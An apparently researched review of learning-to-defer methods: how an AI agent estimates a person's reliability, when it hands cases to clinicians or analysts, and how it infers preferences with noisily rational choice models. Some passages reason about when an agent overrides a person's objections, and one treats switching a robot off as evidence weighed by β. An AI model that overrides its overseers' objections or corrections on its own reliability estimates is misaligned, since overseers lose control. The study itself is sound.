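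This is a serious problem for an agent that has to respond to an objection, because it needs the actual probability that the person is right to apply Bayes' rule. If the agent has rounded an impossible 133% down to 100%, it will assume there is no chance that she would wrongly object, and so multiply the probability of its own answer by zero. Even if it was 99% sure of that answer, it would have to defer to any objection she made, including one that came from misreading the screen.

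Overestimating people's chances of being right also wastes their time. On the tweets, the softmax system handed over 30% of the cases, while Cao and colleagues' system handed over 18% and made slightly fewer errors. When each could hand over at most 10%, the softmax system got 25% wrong and theirs got 15%.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together has another drawback. Leitão and colleagues point out that the classifier can specialise in the cases it keeps and become useless on those it normally hands over. This matters when the person is away or wants a second opinion on one of those cases. An alternative is to train an ordinary classifier first, then a separate model to predict whether the person will be right. Mozannar and Sontag discuss this method and object that it wastes training effort on cases the person would handle better. That is a good objection if the aim is to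 divide up work. But an agent that has to weigh objections needs a sound opinion of its own on every case, so separate models seem the better choice here.

### When the person has answered only a few cases

The methods described so far need the person's answer to every training case, which may mean thousands of answers. Leitão and colleagues, who study fraud detection in online shopping, consider this unrealistic. Analysts might review 5% of purchases, and companies don't hire enough analysts to review the rest just to produce training data.

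The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes a method that Hemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 for predicting a person's answers when she has labelled only a few cases. They train a model, the expertise predictor, to imitate her answers on those cases. The model also learns from cases she has not labelled, which show which inputs resemble one another (semi-supervised learning). It then generates synthetic answers for all the unlabelled cases, and any learning-to-defer method can train on the resulting data. According to the survey, a small number of real answers per category was enough to generate good synthetic ones.

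However, synthetic answers contain no new information about the person. Generating 10,000 imitations of her 50 real answers doesn't make her accuracy any less uncertain, although a training program will treat the imitations as real answers. An agent should therefore count the real answers and be less confident in its estimate when there are few.

Mozannar and Sontag suggested a similar way to fill in a person's missing answers, but Leitão and colleagues explain that it fails if the cases the person answered differ from those they did not. This is normal in practice, because companies send analysts the purchases that software cannot easily classify. An analyst might be right about 70% of these and about 99% of the easy ones. A predictor trained only on her difficult cases may well estimate her accuracy at 70% for every purchase, and an agent that relied on it would override her on easy ones.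 Her record may also lack the correct answers that matter most, those for the purchases she blocked. Usually nobody finds out whether a blocked purchase was fraudulent, so there is no way to check whether she was right to block it.

### When the person is new

A hospital may have plenty of data on its regular radiologists and none on the one filling in tonight. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train one system on many people and let it adapt to a newcomer using a small set of her answers to cases with known labels. A radiologist could provide these answers by diagnosing a few old cases before her shift.

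Their simpler version trains a system for the average person, then briefly continues the training on the newcomer's answers. The other version needs no further training. One network turns each of her answers, together with the case and its true label, into a list of numbers. The average of these lists describes her, and the deferral rule takes this average and each new case as input. Because the system was trained on many people, it has learned how such descriptions relate to what people get right.

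A plain average gives all of a person's answers equal weight, even though their record on cars is most relevant when the new photo shows a car. Tailor and colleagues therefore added attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. This helped in a test where the simulated people were reliable only on certain subcategories, such as some kinds of animal but not others.

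One of their simulations shows the problem with building a system for the average person. It has three people, who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and three groups of cases. The classifier can solve two of the groups perfectly but can only guess between two answers on the third. The system built for the average person treated all three people alike, so it deferred too often to the worst and too rarely to the best. With 60 answers from each person, the adaptive system never deferred to the worst and deferred to the best on the whole third group.

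In tests on ordinary photos, traffic signs and skin lesions, with 50 to 140 answers per person, the adaptive systems had the largest advantage when people had very different strengths. The advantage shrank as people became more alike, since the average then describes everyone well. All of the people in the evaluation were simulated. Half had not appeared in training, but they came from the same population as those who had. The systems could still make wrong predictions about a radiologist who trained in a different tradition or whose skill has changed since she gave her answers.

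When there is no set of answers for a newcomer, the simpler version continues to treat them as an average person. The version that works from a description has no guaranteed behaviour then, and in a test it handled nearly 99% of the cases without deferring. Tailor and colleagues consider this appropriate because not deferring is safe when nothing is known about the person.

Whether the agent should keep a stranger's cases depends on how good the classifier is. In the simulation with three people, a random stranger would be right 59% of the time, and the classifier only 50% of the time on the third group, so keeping those cases would be the worse choice. An agent that treats every stranger this way will override nearly all of them, including the experts. It seems better to start by assuming a stranger is average until there is evidence about them, and Tailor and colleagues mention a separate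 system of this kind as a fallback.

### A test on doctors' decisions

Most of these tests used simulated people. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) used clinicians' recorded decisions. Its system, CoDoC, works with a diagnostic AI that nobody is allowed to modify. The AI scores each mammogram (breast X-ray) for how likely cancer is, and CoDoC uses only this score to decide whether to accept the AI's result or leave the case to the clinicians.

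The researchers trained CoDoC on past cases, using the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome for each. CoDoC estimates how often the clinicians and the AI are each right at each score. Cancers are rare, so it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores instead of relying on a handful of cases at each one. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. A setting determines how much a missed cancer counts compared with a false alarm.

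The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the British screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram, and a further opinion can settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

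CoDoC needed 0.7 human readings per case instead of 2.1. False alarms fell from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%, a reduction of about a fifth, although the paper's summary gives 25%. On American mammograms, with a different AI and a single reader, CoDoC found as many cancers as the readers and correctly cleared 90.9% of healthy women instead of 84.5%. But that test contained only about 30 cancers, too few to give a good estimate of how many CoDoC would miss.

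CoDoC does not account for which clinician will receive a case. Its estimate describes a typical reader at a given score, so it would defer the same cases to two doctors of very different skill. It still helped every reader in the British data whose decisions were not used in training. Compared with each of them working alone, CoDoC detected more cancers, cleared more healthy women, or did both. The average gains were 5.4 percentage points in cancers detected and 0.9 in healthy women cleared. An agent that has to judge one particular doctor's objection would also need to estimate whether she is better or worse than her colleagues.

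A test on tuberculosis showed that there may be nothing to gain from deferring. Three radiologists and five commercial AI systems had examined chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the AI systems but did not improve on the two strongest. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues trained it on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer, it could hardly improve on those two. The radiologists were presumably still right about some X-rays that the AI got wrong, but CoDoC could not identify them from the AI's score.

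All these results come from old records, and no clinician in the study received cases from CoDoC. A clinician who knows that a case was difficult for the software might read it more carefully, and one who sees only hard cases all day might tire sooner. Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies, which would follow new patients, are needed to confirm the benefit.

### Asking the person instead of handing over the case

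*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) questions the handover itself, arguing that choosing between the person's answer and the machine's can waste information from both. The argument starts from a small example, which is easier to follow with illnesses in place of symbols.

Suppose there are four equally common illnesses, A, B, C and D. The agent sees a scan, which narrows the possibilities to A and C or to B and D. The doctor has heard the patient's history, which narrows them to A and B or to C and D. The agent and the doctor each have to guess between two illnesses, and each is right half the time. No deferral rule based on the scan can do better than 50%, because the scan doesn't show which of them has guessed correctly. Together, though, the scan and the history always identify the illness.

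Say the patient has A. The agent guesses C and the doctor guesses B, so the answer will be wrong whether the agent defers or overrides her. But her wrong answer gives the agent the information it was missing. She would only say B if the history pointed to A or B, and the scan has ruled out B, so the answer must be A. Kerrigan and colleagues' formula would also give A, since her confusion matrix would show that she sometimes says B when the illness is A and never when it is C.

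Pugnana and colleagues therefore train a second classifier that takes the person's input as well as the case. A separate rule determines when to ask the person, based on how much the second classifier is expected to improve on the first. The agent then only has to estimate how much the person's input would reduce the error, not whether the person is more likely to be right than the agent, so someone less accurate than the agent may still be worth asking.

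They tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each of which at least three physicians had checked for four conditions. The task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. When the second classifier received only a simulated physician's verdict of "healthy" or "not healthy", it did no better than ordinary deferral. This fits the earlier example with two options, in which Bayes' rule and the basic rule had the same threshold. Combining can help more when there are more than two answers or the person can give more than a verdict.

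In a second version, the classifier received the share of physicians who had reported each of the four conditions. Accuracy was then up to about 5% higher than with deferral. Some of this gain may come from the extra opinions, because the shares pool at least three physicians' opinions while deferral used only one simulated verdict. The gain was largest when the system consulted physicians on about 90% of the X-rays, which saved them little work.

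*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies a similar idea to numerical predictions. It studies how a system can learn to correct an expert's figure after asking for it, whereas standard systems either use the figure unchanged or ignore it. If a valuer's house prices were always 10% too high, a system that could only accept or reject them would rate her as unreliable and stop asking, but one that had learned to divide them by 1.1 would get the right price every time.

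## Reliability that changes over time, and feedback the agent sees only when it defers

The methods so far assume that a person's chance of being right about a case stays the same over time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) argue that it often changes. In one of their examples, 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) of 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

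The figures come from *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), which is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. The radiologists read test cases at workshops, and a third of the cases were cancers. The conference version, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), reports 197 readings, so each radiologist apparently took the test once. The study therefore compares different people at different hours and can't show that any radiologist got worse. Specificity also returned to 81.39% in the mid-afternoon, then dropped again to 73.95%. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading mammograms focus on early morning and mid afternoon*, the researchers ruled out fatigue because the sessions were too short. They suggested that radiologists become more cautious in the late morning and report cancer whenever they have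 any doubt.

If so, the radiologists resemble the nervous supervisor. The study found no significant change in cancer detection, but false alarms rose from 17% to 28% of healthy women. A report of cancer that multiplied the odds of cancer by 5 in the early morning would multiply them by only about 3 in the late morning. Allegretto, in *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*, reports a similar pattern in clinical data, where the odds of a radiologist calling a woman back after a 3D mammogram rose by 7% with each hour of the day. However, *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection*, which tested 69 experienced radiologists at assigned hours, found no effect.

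Studies that follow the same people are more useful here. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Their first reading differed in a major way from the final one in 2% of reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. Reliability may also change in different directions for different people. In a small experiment in Alshabibi's thesis *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms* (2022), ten radiologists read a test set without breaks. Towards the end, the experienced ones got better at finding cancers, while the less experienced ones got worse.

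Mou and colleagues also looked at 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small photos. Only 18 lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session, and nine of those had passed the attention checks. Some workers' accuracy changed sharply. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photos and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% around photos 100 to 120 and then recovered.

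### A deferral rule with a memory

A change in accuracy matters to the agent only if it changes who is more likely to be right. Mou and colleagues therefore keep the basic rule but let the person's probability of being right depend on time. Their main system uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory (a list of numbers) from one case to the next:

1. An encoder turns the new case into a list of numbers.
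2. The recurrent network combines this list with its memory and with a record of whether the person's last checked answer was right.
3. The updated memory gives a score for deferring, which the system compares with the scores of the labels.
4. If deferring has the highest score, the person answers. Once someone has checked the answer, the result goes into the record.
5. If the system keeps the case, it learns nothing new about the person, and the record stays as it was.

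Training sums the ordinary learning-to-defer loss over the session. For every training case, the network sees whether the person was right, but in use it sees this only for the cases it defers.

Mou and colleagues compared this system with one that ignores time and uses a single deferral rule for the whole session. They also tested a simpler alternative that has a separate rule for each position in the session but ignores the person's record. All the drifting experts in the main tests were simulated. Their accuracy followed the curves of three real workers in the photo task, and curves that Mou and colleagues invented in the hate speech task, which used tweets.

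| Task and simulated drift | Time-blind | Separate rule for each position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, sharp late deterioration | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Photos, temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Photos, milder decline in the second half | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
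| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues measured how often the system gives a higher score to an X-ray with a given condition than to one without it. This rose from 79.2% with the time-blind system to 83.6% with the recurrent network, and from 77.4% to 80.6% in a version based on emergency department data. They based the timing of the drift on a study of radiology trainees, whose reports needed more changes as the day went on. But at a realistic size, the drift was too small to change who should decide, so they amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. Real radiologists' accuracy on this dataset ranged from 69.5% to 88.5%. The X-ray results show that the system can follow large swings, but they are little evidence of how much a hospital would gain.

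The person's record also contributed surprisingly little. When Mou and colleagues withheld it in the photo tests, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Most of the gain came from learning in training when the simulated worker deteriorated, which was at the same point in every session. When they replayed the three workers' real answers, the system beat the time-blind one by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain could be due to chance. But they had drawn the accuracy curves from these same answers, so the system had already learned when each lapse would come.

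A real person probably won't lapse at the same photo every day. When Mou and colleagues added a brief 15-point drop in accuracy unseen in training, the record helped more, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The network could also do badly when a session ran longer than those in training. In one such test, where the worker was also 10 points less accurate than expected, it did 1.6 points worse than the time-blind system. The separate rules, which reused the last rule beyond the training length, still did better than the time-blind system.

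### When asking tires the person

In Mou and colleagues' simulations, a person is equally tired at photo 40 whether the system has handed over all 39 earlier photos or none. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead tie accuracy to workload, meaning the number of cases the person has handled so far. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

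accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here n is the workload, m is the workload at which half the decline has happened, and k sets how sudden the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, the person starts at 90%, reaches nearly 100% after 10 cases, then falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100.

Each handover now affects later ones. If a system uses the person's best hour for cases it could almost have solved itself, they will be tired when a hard one arrives. The basic rule doesn't account for this because it is applied to one case at a time. Zhang and colleagues therefore train their system, FALCON, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. FALCON runs through many simulated sessions and gets a point for every correct final answer, whether the answer comes from FALCON or the person. A penalty keeps the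 share of cases it hands over within a set range.

Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over every division of the work, from the person deciding everything to the AI deciding everything. On four image datasets, FALCON was between 0.9 and 3.0 points better than the best of four systems that assume constant skill. On one dataset they also varied the fatigue and trained every system on the pattern it would face. FALCON's lead was 0.8 points when the person hardly tired and 5.0 when they tired quickly. The people were again simulated. One test took its fatigue pattern from a published curve in which radiologists' correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but applied it to a simulated expert labelling colon tissue.

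FALCON uses the number of cases a person has handled but not whether they got them right, so it can't detect that they are tiring unusually fast today. It also doesn't model recovery within a session, even after a long break. The recurrent network can use the person's mistakes, and its design doesn't assume that performance declines in any particular way. An agent working with one person all day would need both the case count and the record of mistakes.

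### What the agent never finds out

Selective feedback is another problem with using a record of someone's answers, even if their skill never changes. The agent usually learns whether they are right only on the cases it defers to them, so its current estimate of their reliability determines what evidence it gets next.

Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its own answer in every case and defers whenever it estimates the person's accuracy at 80% or more. Its prior is equivalent to having seen the person answer ten cases, eight of them correctly, so its estimate starts at 80% and it defers on the first case. The person's true accuracy is 85%, so there is a 15% chance that they get this case wrong. If they do, the estimate drops to 8/11, or 73%, and the agent handles the next case itself. That gives it no new evidence about the person, so the estimate stays at 73% and the agent never defers again.

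A good start reduces the risk that the agent stops asking, but does not remove it. With this prior, the agent stops as soon as more than a fifth of the person's answers so far have been wrong, so a mistake on any of the first four cases is enough. Over an unlimited run, there is a 71% chance that the agent eventually stops asking this person, even though they are more accurate than it is. It then makes 20 errors per 100 cases instead of 15.

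The agent can keep an underestimate forever, but it eventually corrects an overestimate. If the person is right only 75% of the time, the agent keeps consulting them and seeing their mistakes until its estimate falls below 80%. Drift makes underestimates a bigger problem, because an agent that rightly stops consulting a tired person at six in the evening can't notice that they are fresh again the next morning. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own system.

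People who object without being asked give the agent more to learn from, but it can learn from overriding them only if it can later find out who was right. If an analyst says a purchase is fraudulent and the agent approves it anyway, an unpaid bill may later show that she was right. If she says a purchase is honest and the agent blocks it, usually nobody finds out.

### Asking even when the estimate is low

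The simplest remedy is to keep consulting the person occasionally. Suppose the agent in the example still hands over a random 5% of cases after the first mistake. The estimate would take 16 more answers on average, or about 320 cases, to return to 80%. If the person were right only 60% of the time, these random handovers would lower the agent's overall accuracy by one percentage point.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns while it works ("online" learning). The available experts can change, and the system finds out only whether the option it chose was right. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random. In the main version, the chance of a random pick is 50% for the first eight cases, 10% at case 1,000 and 1% at case one million. The system gives more weight to results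 from options it was unlikely to choose. If it had a 5% chance of consulting an expert and did so, it counts the result twenty times, which makes up on average for the 19 times out of 20 when it would not have seen that expert's result.

Success is measured by regret, the extra loss compared with the best single deferral rule chosen in hindsight. Over T cases, expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero. If one option is almost certainly the best in every case, the bound improves to √T. For a million cases, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before multiplying by constants that can be large. The proof also relies on technical assumptions about how well a linear rule can fit the problem.

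Dang and colleagues tested the system on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories and guessed on the others. The categories each expert knew changed during the test, and the system kept choosing experts who were mostly right on the cases it gave them.

This method is a poor fit for an agent with a tired human partner, for two reasons. First, it picks randomly among the labels as well as the experts. With four categories and three available experts, four in seven random picks are arbitrary answers, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. Picking randomly only among the experts would be safer. Second, the proof assumes that the agent's choices don't affect the experts' future accuracy, so it doesn't cover the people in Zhang and colleagues' model, who become less accurate the more the agent asks them.

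### Delayed answers and doubts about oneself

An agent can also cut off its feedback by overrating itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either lets a language model answer a question or puts the question in a queue for experts. The experts are always right, and the system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It learns whether the model was right only on the questions it sends to experts, and only once an expert has answered them. A few lucky answers from the model can therefore lead the system to overestimate the model's accuracy and stop sending questions.

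The remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the evidence. If the model has answered ten out of ten questions correctly at some confidence level, and the system expects 100,000 questions in all, this estimate is only 25%. After 100 out of 100, it is 87%. The system therefore keeps sending questions until it has good evidence that the model can handle them. When many questions are already waiting, it also lets the model answer some that it would otherwise send.

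Regret is the extra loss from wrong answers, expert time and waiting, compared with a system that knows the model's accuracy from the start. It grows with the logarithm of T if every confidence level is clearly on one side of the point where deferring becomes worthwhile, and roughly with √T in the worst case. Saketos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general.

They tested the method with two models on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions. A less cautious variant had the lowest regret in all six tests. Treating the model's confidence as its accuracy worked fairly well on the mathematics. On the medical questions it produced 20 to 65 times as much regret as the best variant, because the models were often confidently wrong. The larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its attempts agreed.

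The same idea works in reverse for a person's reliability. An agent could use the highest accuracy that fits the evidence and defer if that is at least 80%. After the first mistake in the earlier example, the 95% range for the person's accuracy still reaches 93%, so the agent would defer again. But it would also take longer to stop deferring to someone who is unreliable.

The assumption that experts are always right is harder to apply here. Suppose there are two possible answers, the agent is right 90% of the time, the person is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 78% of cases. An agent that treated the person's answers as the truth would therefore estimate its own accuracy at 78% and defer to someone less accurate than itself.

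### Learning to correct someone before giving up on them

A correction that the system is still learning can also make a useful person look unreliable. The valuer's prices, for example, were always 10% too high. If the system at first divides them by 1.05 instead of 1.1, the results are still almost 5% too high. If it counts this remaining error as evidence that she is unreliable, it may stop asking her before it has learned the right correction.

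*A Query Is Not a Commitment* deals with this by estimating how accurate an expert could be after the best available correction. It bounds how much of the past error could have come from the system's own learning, and favours asking experts whose corrected answers might still be worth the fee. A new expert starts with a correction based partly on other experts, and the system saves each expert's own correction for when they return.

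The regret bound is √T × log(T + 1), measured against a system that always knows whom to ask and which correction to use. On four streams of data, the method had a lower total of errors and fees than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. However, the system receives the true outcome every time, even when it asks no one. That is realistic for weather forecasts, where the temperature becomes known anyway, but not for the blocked purchases.

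An agent can also get feedback without handing over a live decision, by asking the person about old cases with known answers. Tailor and colleagues use such cases to introduce a system to a new person. A few each morning could also show whether someone has recovered from the previous day's fatigue. These cases would still take the person's time, and under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions each would be as tiring as a real one.

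## Measuring how consistently a person chooses what they want

The methods so far compare a person's answers with the truth, or with other people's answers to the same question. Neither comparison works for the homeowner's thermostat setting, because it expresses what she wants. The agent sees only her choices, so it has to infer her goal from them while allowing for mistakes.

### The noisily rational choice model

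Researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write this noisily rational model as

P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / Σₖ e^(β × r(k))

Here r(c) is the value of option c to the person, the sum runs over all the options she has, and β is her rationality coefficient. With two options, only the gap between their values matters:

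P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

A person with a β of 0 chooses at random. If the gap is 1, she picks the better option 62% of the time with a β of 0.5, 73% with a β of 1 and 95% with a β of 3. The size of the gap matters as much as β does. With a β of 1, she picks the better option 98% of the time when the gap is 4, but only 52% of the time when it is 0.1.

Here, a larger β always means a more reliable person, but some papers define β the other way round. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) divides the gap by β, so a β of 0 describes someone who always chooses correctly and a very large β describes someone who chooses at random. GLAD's formula has the same form as the one above, but its β is the easiness of an item.

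A person can make a choice without seeing a list of options. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among all the routes someone could have shown a robot, and a push on its arm as a choice among all possible pushes. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to have it stop rather than do whatever it was about to do. An objection is therefore evidence about what the person wants, and β determines how strong that evidence is.

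Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the homeowner prefers 20 degrees to 23 by 2 points, and a 20% chance that she prefers 23 by 2 points. She then sets the dial to 23. If her β is 0.5, she gets such choices right 73% of the time, and by Bayes' rule there is still a 60% chance that she prefers 20. If her β is 2, she gets them right 98% of the time, and the chance drops to 7%.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using this formula. Suppose the agent knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the formulas that fit this fact, theirs has the highest entropy, which means it assumes the least about anything else. A larger average shortfall gives a smaller β.

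### Estimating β from tasks with a known goal

The simplest way to estimate β is to give the person a goal and see how well she pursues it. Suppose the agent sets her 20 practice tasks and tells her how many points each option is worth. The better option is always worth 1 point more, and she picks it 18 times. Her odds of choosing well are 18 to 2, or 9 to 1. The formula sets these odds equal to e^(β × gap), and the gap is 1, so β = ln 9, or about 2.2.

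Twenty choices give only a rough estimate. With the uniform prior described earlier, there is a 95% chance that her accuracy on such tasks is between 70% and 97%, which puts β between 0.8 and 3.5. If she had picked the better option all 20 times, the estimate of β would be infinite, and the agent would assume she never makes mistakes. Adding one imaginary right choice and one imaginary wrong choice lowers the estimate to ln 21, about 3.0.

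If the gaps differ from task to task, the agent looks for the β that makes her actual choices most probable. This is the β at which her expected point total under the formula equals the total she earned.

The agent has to know the goal because choices alone don't reveal β. Suppose the homeowner chooses 20 degrees over 23 in 73% of cases. A value gap of 1 with a β of 1 predicts this rate, as does a gap of 2 with a β of 0.5 or a gap of 10 with a β of 0.1. If the agent doubles all the values and halves β, its predictions stay the same. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that choices determine only the product of β and the gap, however many choices there are.

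A person may therefore choose almost evenly between two options either because she hardly cares which one she gets or because she cares a lot but finds the difference hard to see. Xing worries that a well-written but subtly misleading answer from a language model may get almost half the votes, and that standard training would then treat it as almost as good as the honest one.

If β is the same for every question, the agent can use the product alone to rank a person's options and estimate how likely she is to pick the better of two. But it needs the size of the gap itself to weigh her wishes against something measured in other units, such as the price of gas or what her husband wants.

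One way around the problem is to fix the scale by convention. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the values of many items and the β of many workers together, without any practice tasks. After each round of estimation, they rescale the values to a standard spread and adjust every β to match. The resulting β measures a worker's consistency relative to the rest of the group, but has no meaning outside it.

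Shejole and colleagues' largest test used 250,249 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. Their method ordered 79.21% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a model that ignored differences between workers. The gain may have been so small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. Estimating β helped much more in tests that included simulated workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers.

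Response times may help separate β from the gap. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, 31,854 times in all. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time gave 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for a single choice. An agent would still need many response times to learn much, and a slow answer can also mean the person was distracted.

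### Testing a fitted β

Many systems set β to 1 instead of estimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how much harm this does. In the main simulations, a robot had to cross a grid of 100 tiles in four colours. Each colour was worth a certain number of points, which the robot had to learn from a simulated person.

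The person could give three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, she steered across the grid herself. In a comparison, she picked the better of two routes. For an emergency stop, she chose where the robot should halt on its planned route.

To estimate β for one kind of feedback, Ghosal and colleagues gave the person four random sets of colour values and collected five responses to each. The robot then received five responses based on a new set of values it didn't know, and planned a route using its best guess of those values. The researchers scored the route by its regret, which is 0 if the robot does as well as it would if it knew the true values and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

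The 20 practice responses were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05, and the robot did about as well as one that knew the true β. A robot that assumed a β of 1 did much worse when the simulated person was noisier than it assumed. When the person was more consistent than it assumed, its routes were hardly any worse, but its estimates of the colour values were less accurate.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method with seven real people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of colour values, but no emergency stops. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The figure on the screen moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the person didn't press a key. The comparisons had no time limit, and people could see how long each route spent on each colour.

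For each set of values, the robot estimated β from the person's responses to the other four sets. With demonstrations, it did better than a robot that assumed a β of 1 (p = 0.02). With comparisons, there was no clear difference (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). These results are averages over 35 trials, but only seven people took part, which is too few to tell much about how the benefit varies from person to person.

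The experiment also required people to adopt a goal that someone else had given them, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside a laboratory. Even if people can do this, the estimate may not apply to their own goals. The homeowner might make mistakes with an unfamiliar table of points but hardly any when she decides how warm she wants her bedroom, or she might concentrate during the test and be careless at home.

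### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why the robot suffered more from overestimating β than from underestimating it:

1. If the person always chooses the best option, her true reward function is among the best explanations of her choices, whatever β the robot assumes.
2. The higher the β the robot assumes, the more confident it becomes about what she wants.
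3. If she makes a mistake, the probability that the robot assigns to her choice under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

The third proposition describes the main danger, which is assuming too high a β. If she picks an option worth 2 points less than the best one, the probability of that choice under her true reward function is at most e^(−2β). That is 14% if the robot assumes a β of 1, but about 1 in 22,000 if it assumes a β of 5. With the higher β, a single slip would nearly rule out what she wants. If the robot assumes too low a β, it learns less from each choice, but it can make up for this by watching more of them.

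The first two propositions have exceptions. Suppose the agent knows that the homeowner prefers 20 degrees to 23, and considers it equally likely that she prefers it by half a point or by 5 points. She chooses 20. With a β of 1, the probability of this choice is 62% if her preference is mild and 99% if it is strong. The strong preference is therefore the better explanation, even if the mild one is true. This contradicts the first proposition, whose proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. With a very large β, she would almost certainly choose 20 in either case, so the agent would learn almost nothing from her choice about how strong her preference is. It would then be less confident than with a β of 1, which contradicts the second proposition.

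Ghosal and colleagues recommend assuming a low β when there is no good estimate, and this general advice still seems sound. When they lowered the assumed β to 0.5 for a simulated short-sighted person, the robot did almost as well as with a fitted β, and when they raised it to 5, the robot did worse. But the advice is about learning what someone wants. If the agent also uses β to decide whether to obey, a value that is too low can do other damage.

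Underestimating β also does harm when the robot chooses which kind of feedback to ask for. In one simulation, the person's β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for emergency stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the robot assumed 1 for all three. Much of the harm came from asking for the wrong kind of feedback, because the robot underestimated how reliable her comparisons were.

The best kind of feedback can depend on how consistent the person is (β), even when β is the same for every kind. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a very consistent person, but comparisons were better from a noisy one. A noisy person who can show any route will often show one that reveals little about her goal. With a comparison, the robot can choose two routes that differ in exactly the way it needs to learn about.

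### A different β for each person and question

People differ widely in how consistently they choose. In the experiment with tilted bars, β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. If one bar were better by a single step on the experiment's scale, the least consistent person would choose it about 61% of the time and the most consistent about 94%.

An agent that can choose whom to ask shouldn't always pick the person with the highest β. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) shows that a less consistent person can be more informative, because how often she makes mistakes depends on how much better one option is than the other. Someone with a β of 50 will practically always choose the better of two options, whether it is ahead by 1 point or 3. Someone with a β of 0.5 will choose it 62% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, so after enough answers the agent can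 tell whether the gap is 1 point or 3.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this matters. A system recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of papers are more relevant to her. One conference has mostly application papers and some theory papers, which are nearly useless to her. Another has mostly benchmark papers. To choose between them, the system needs to know how much more relevant application papers are than benchmark papers, and a professor who always ranks them correctly can't show this. In simulations, a system that chose which professor to ask and when got more reward than one that was assigned a professor at random. However, the system can only learn from a professor's mistakes in this way if it knows the professor's β.

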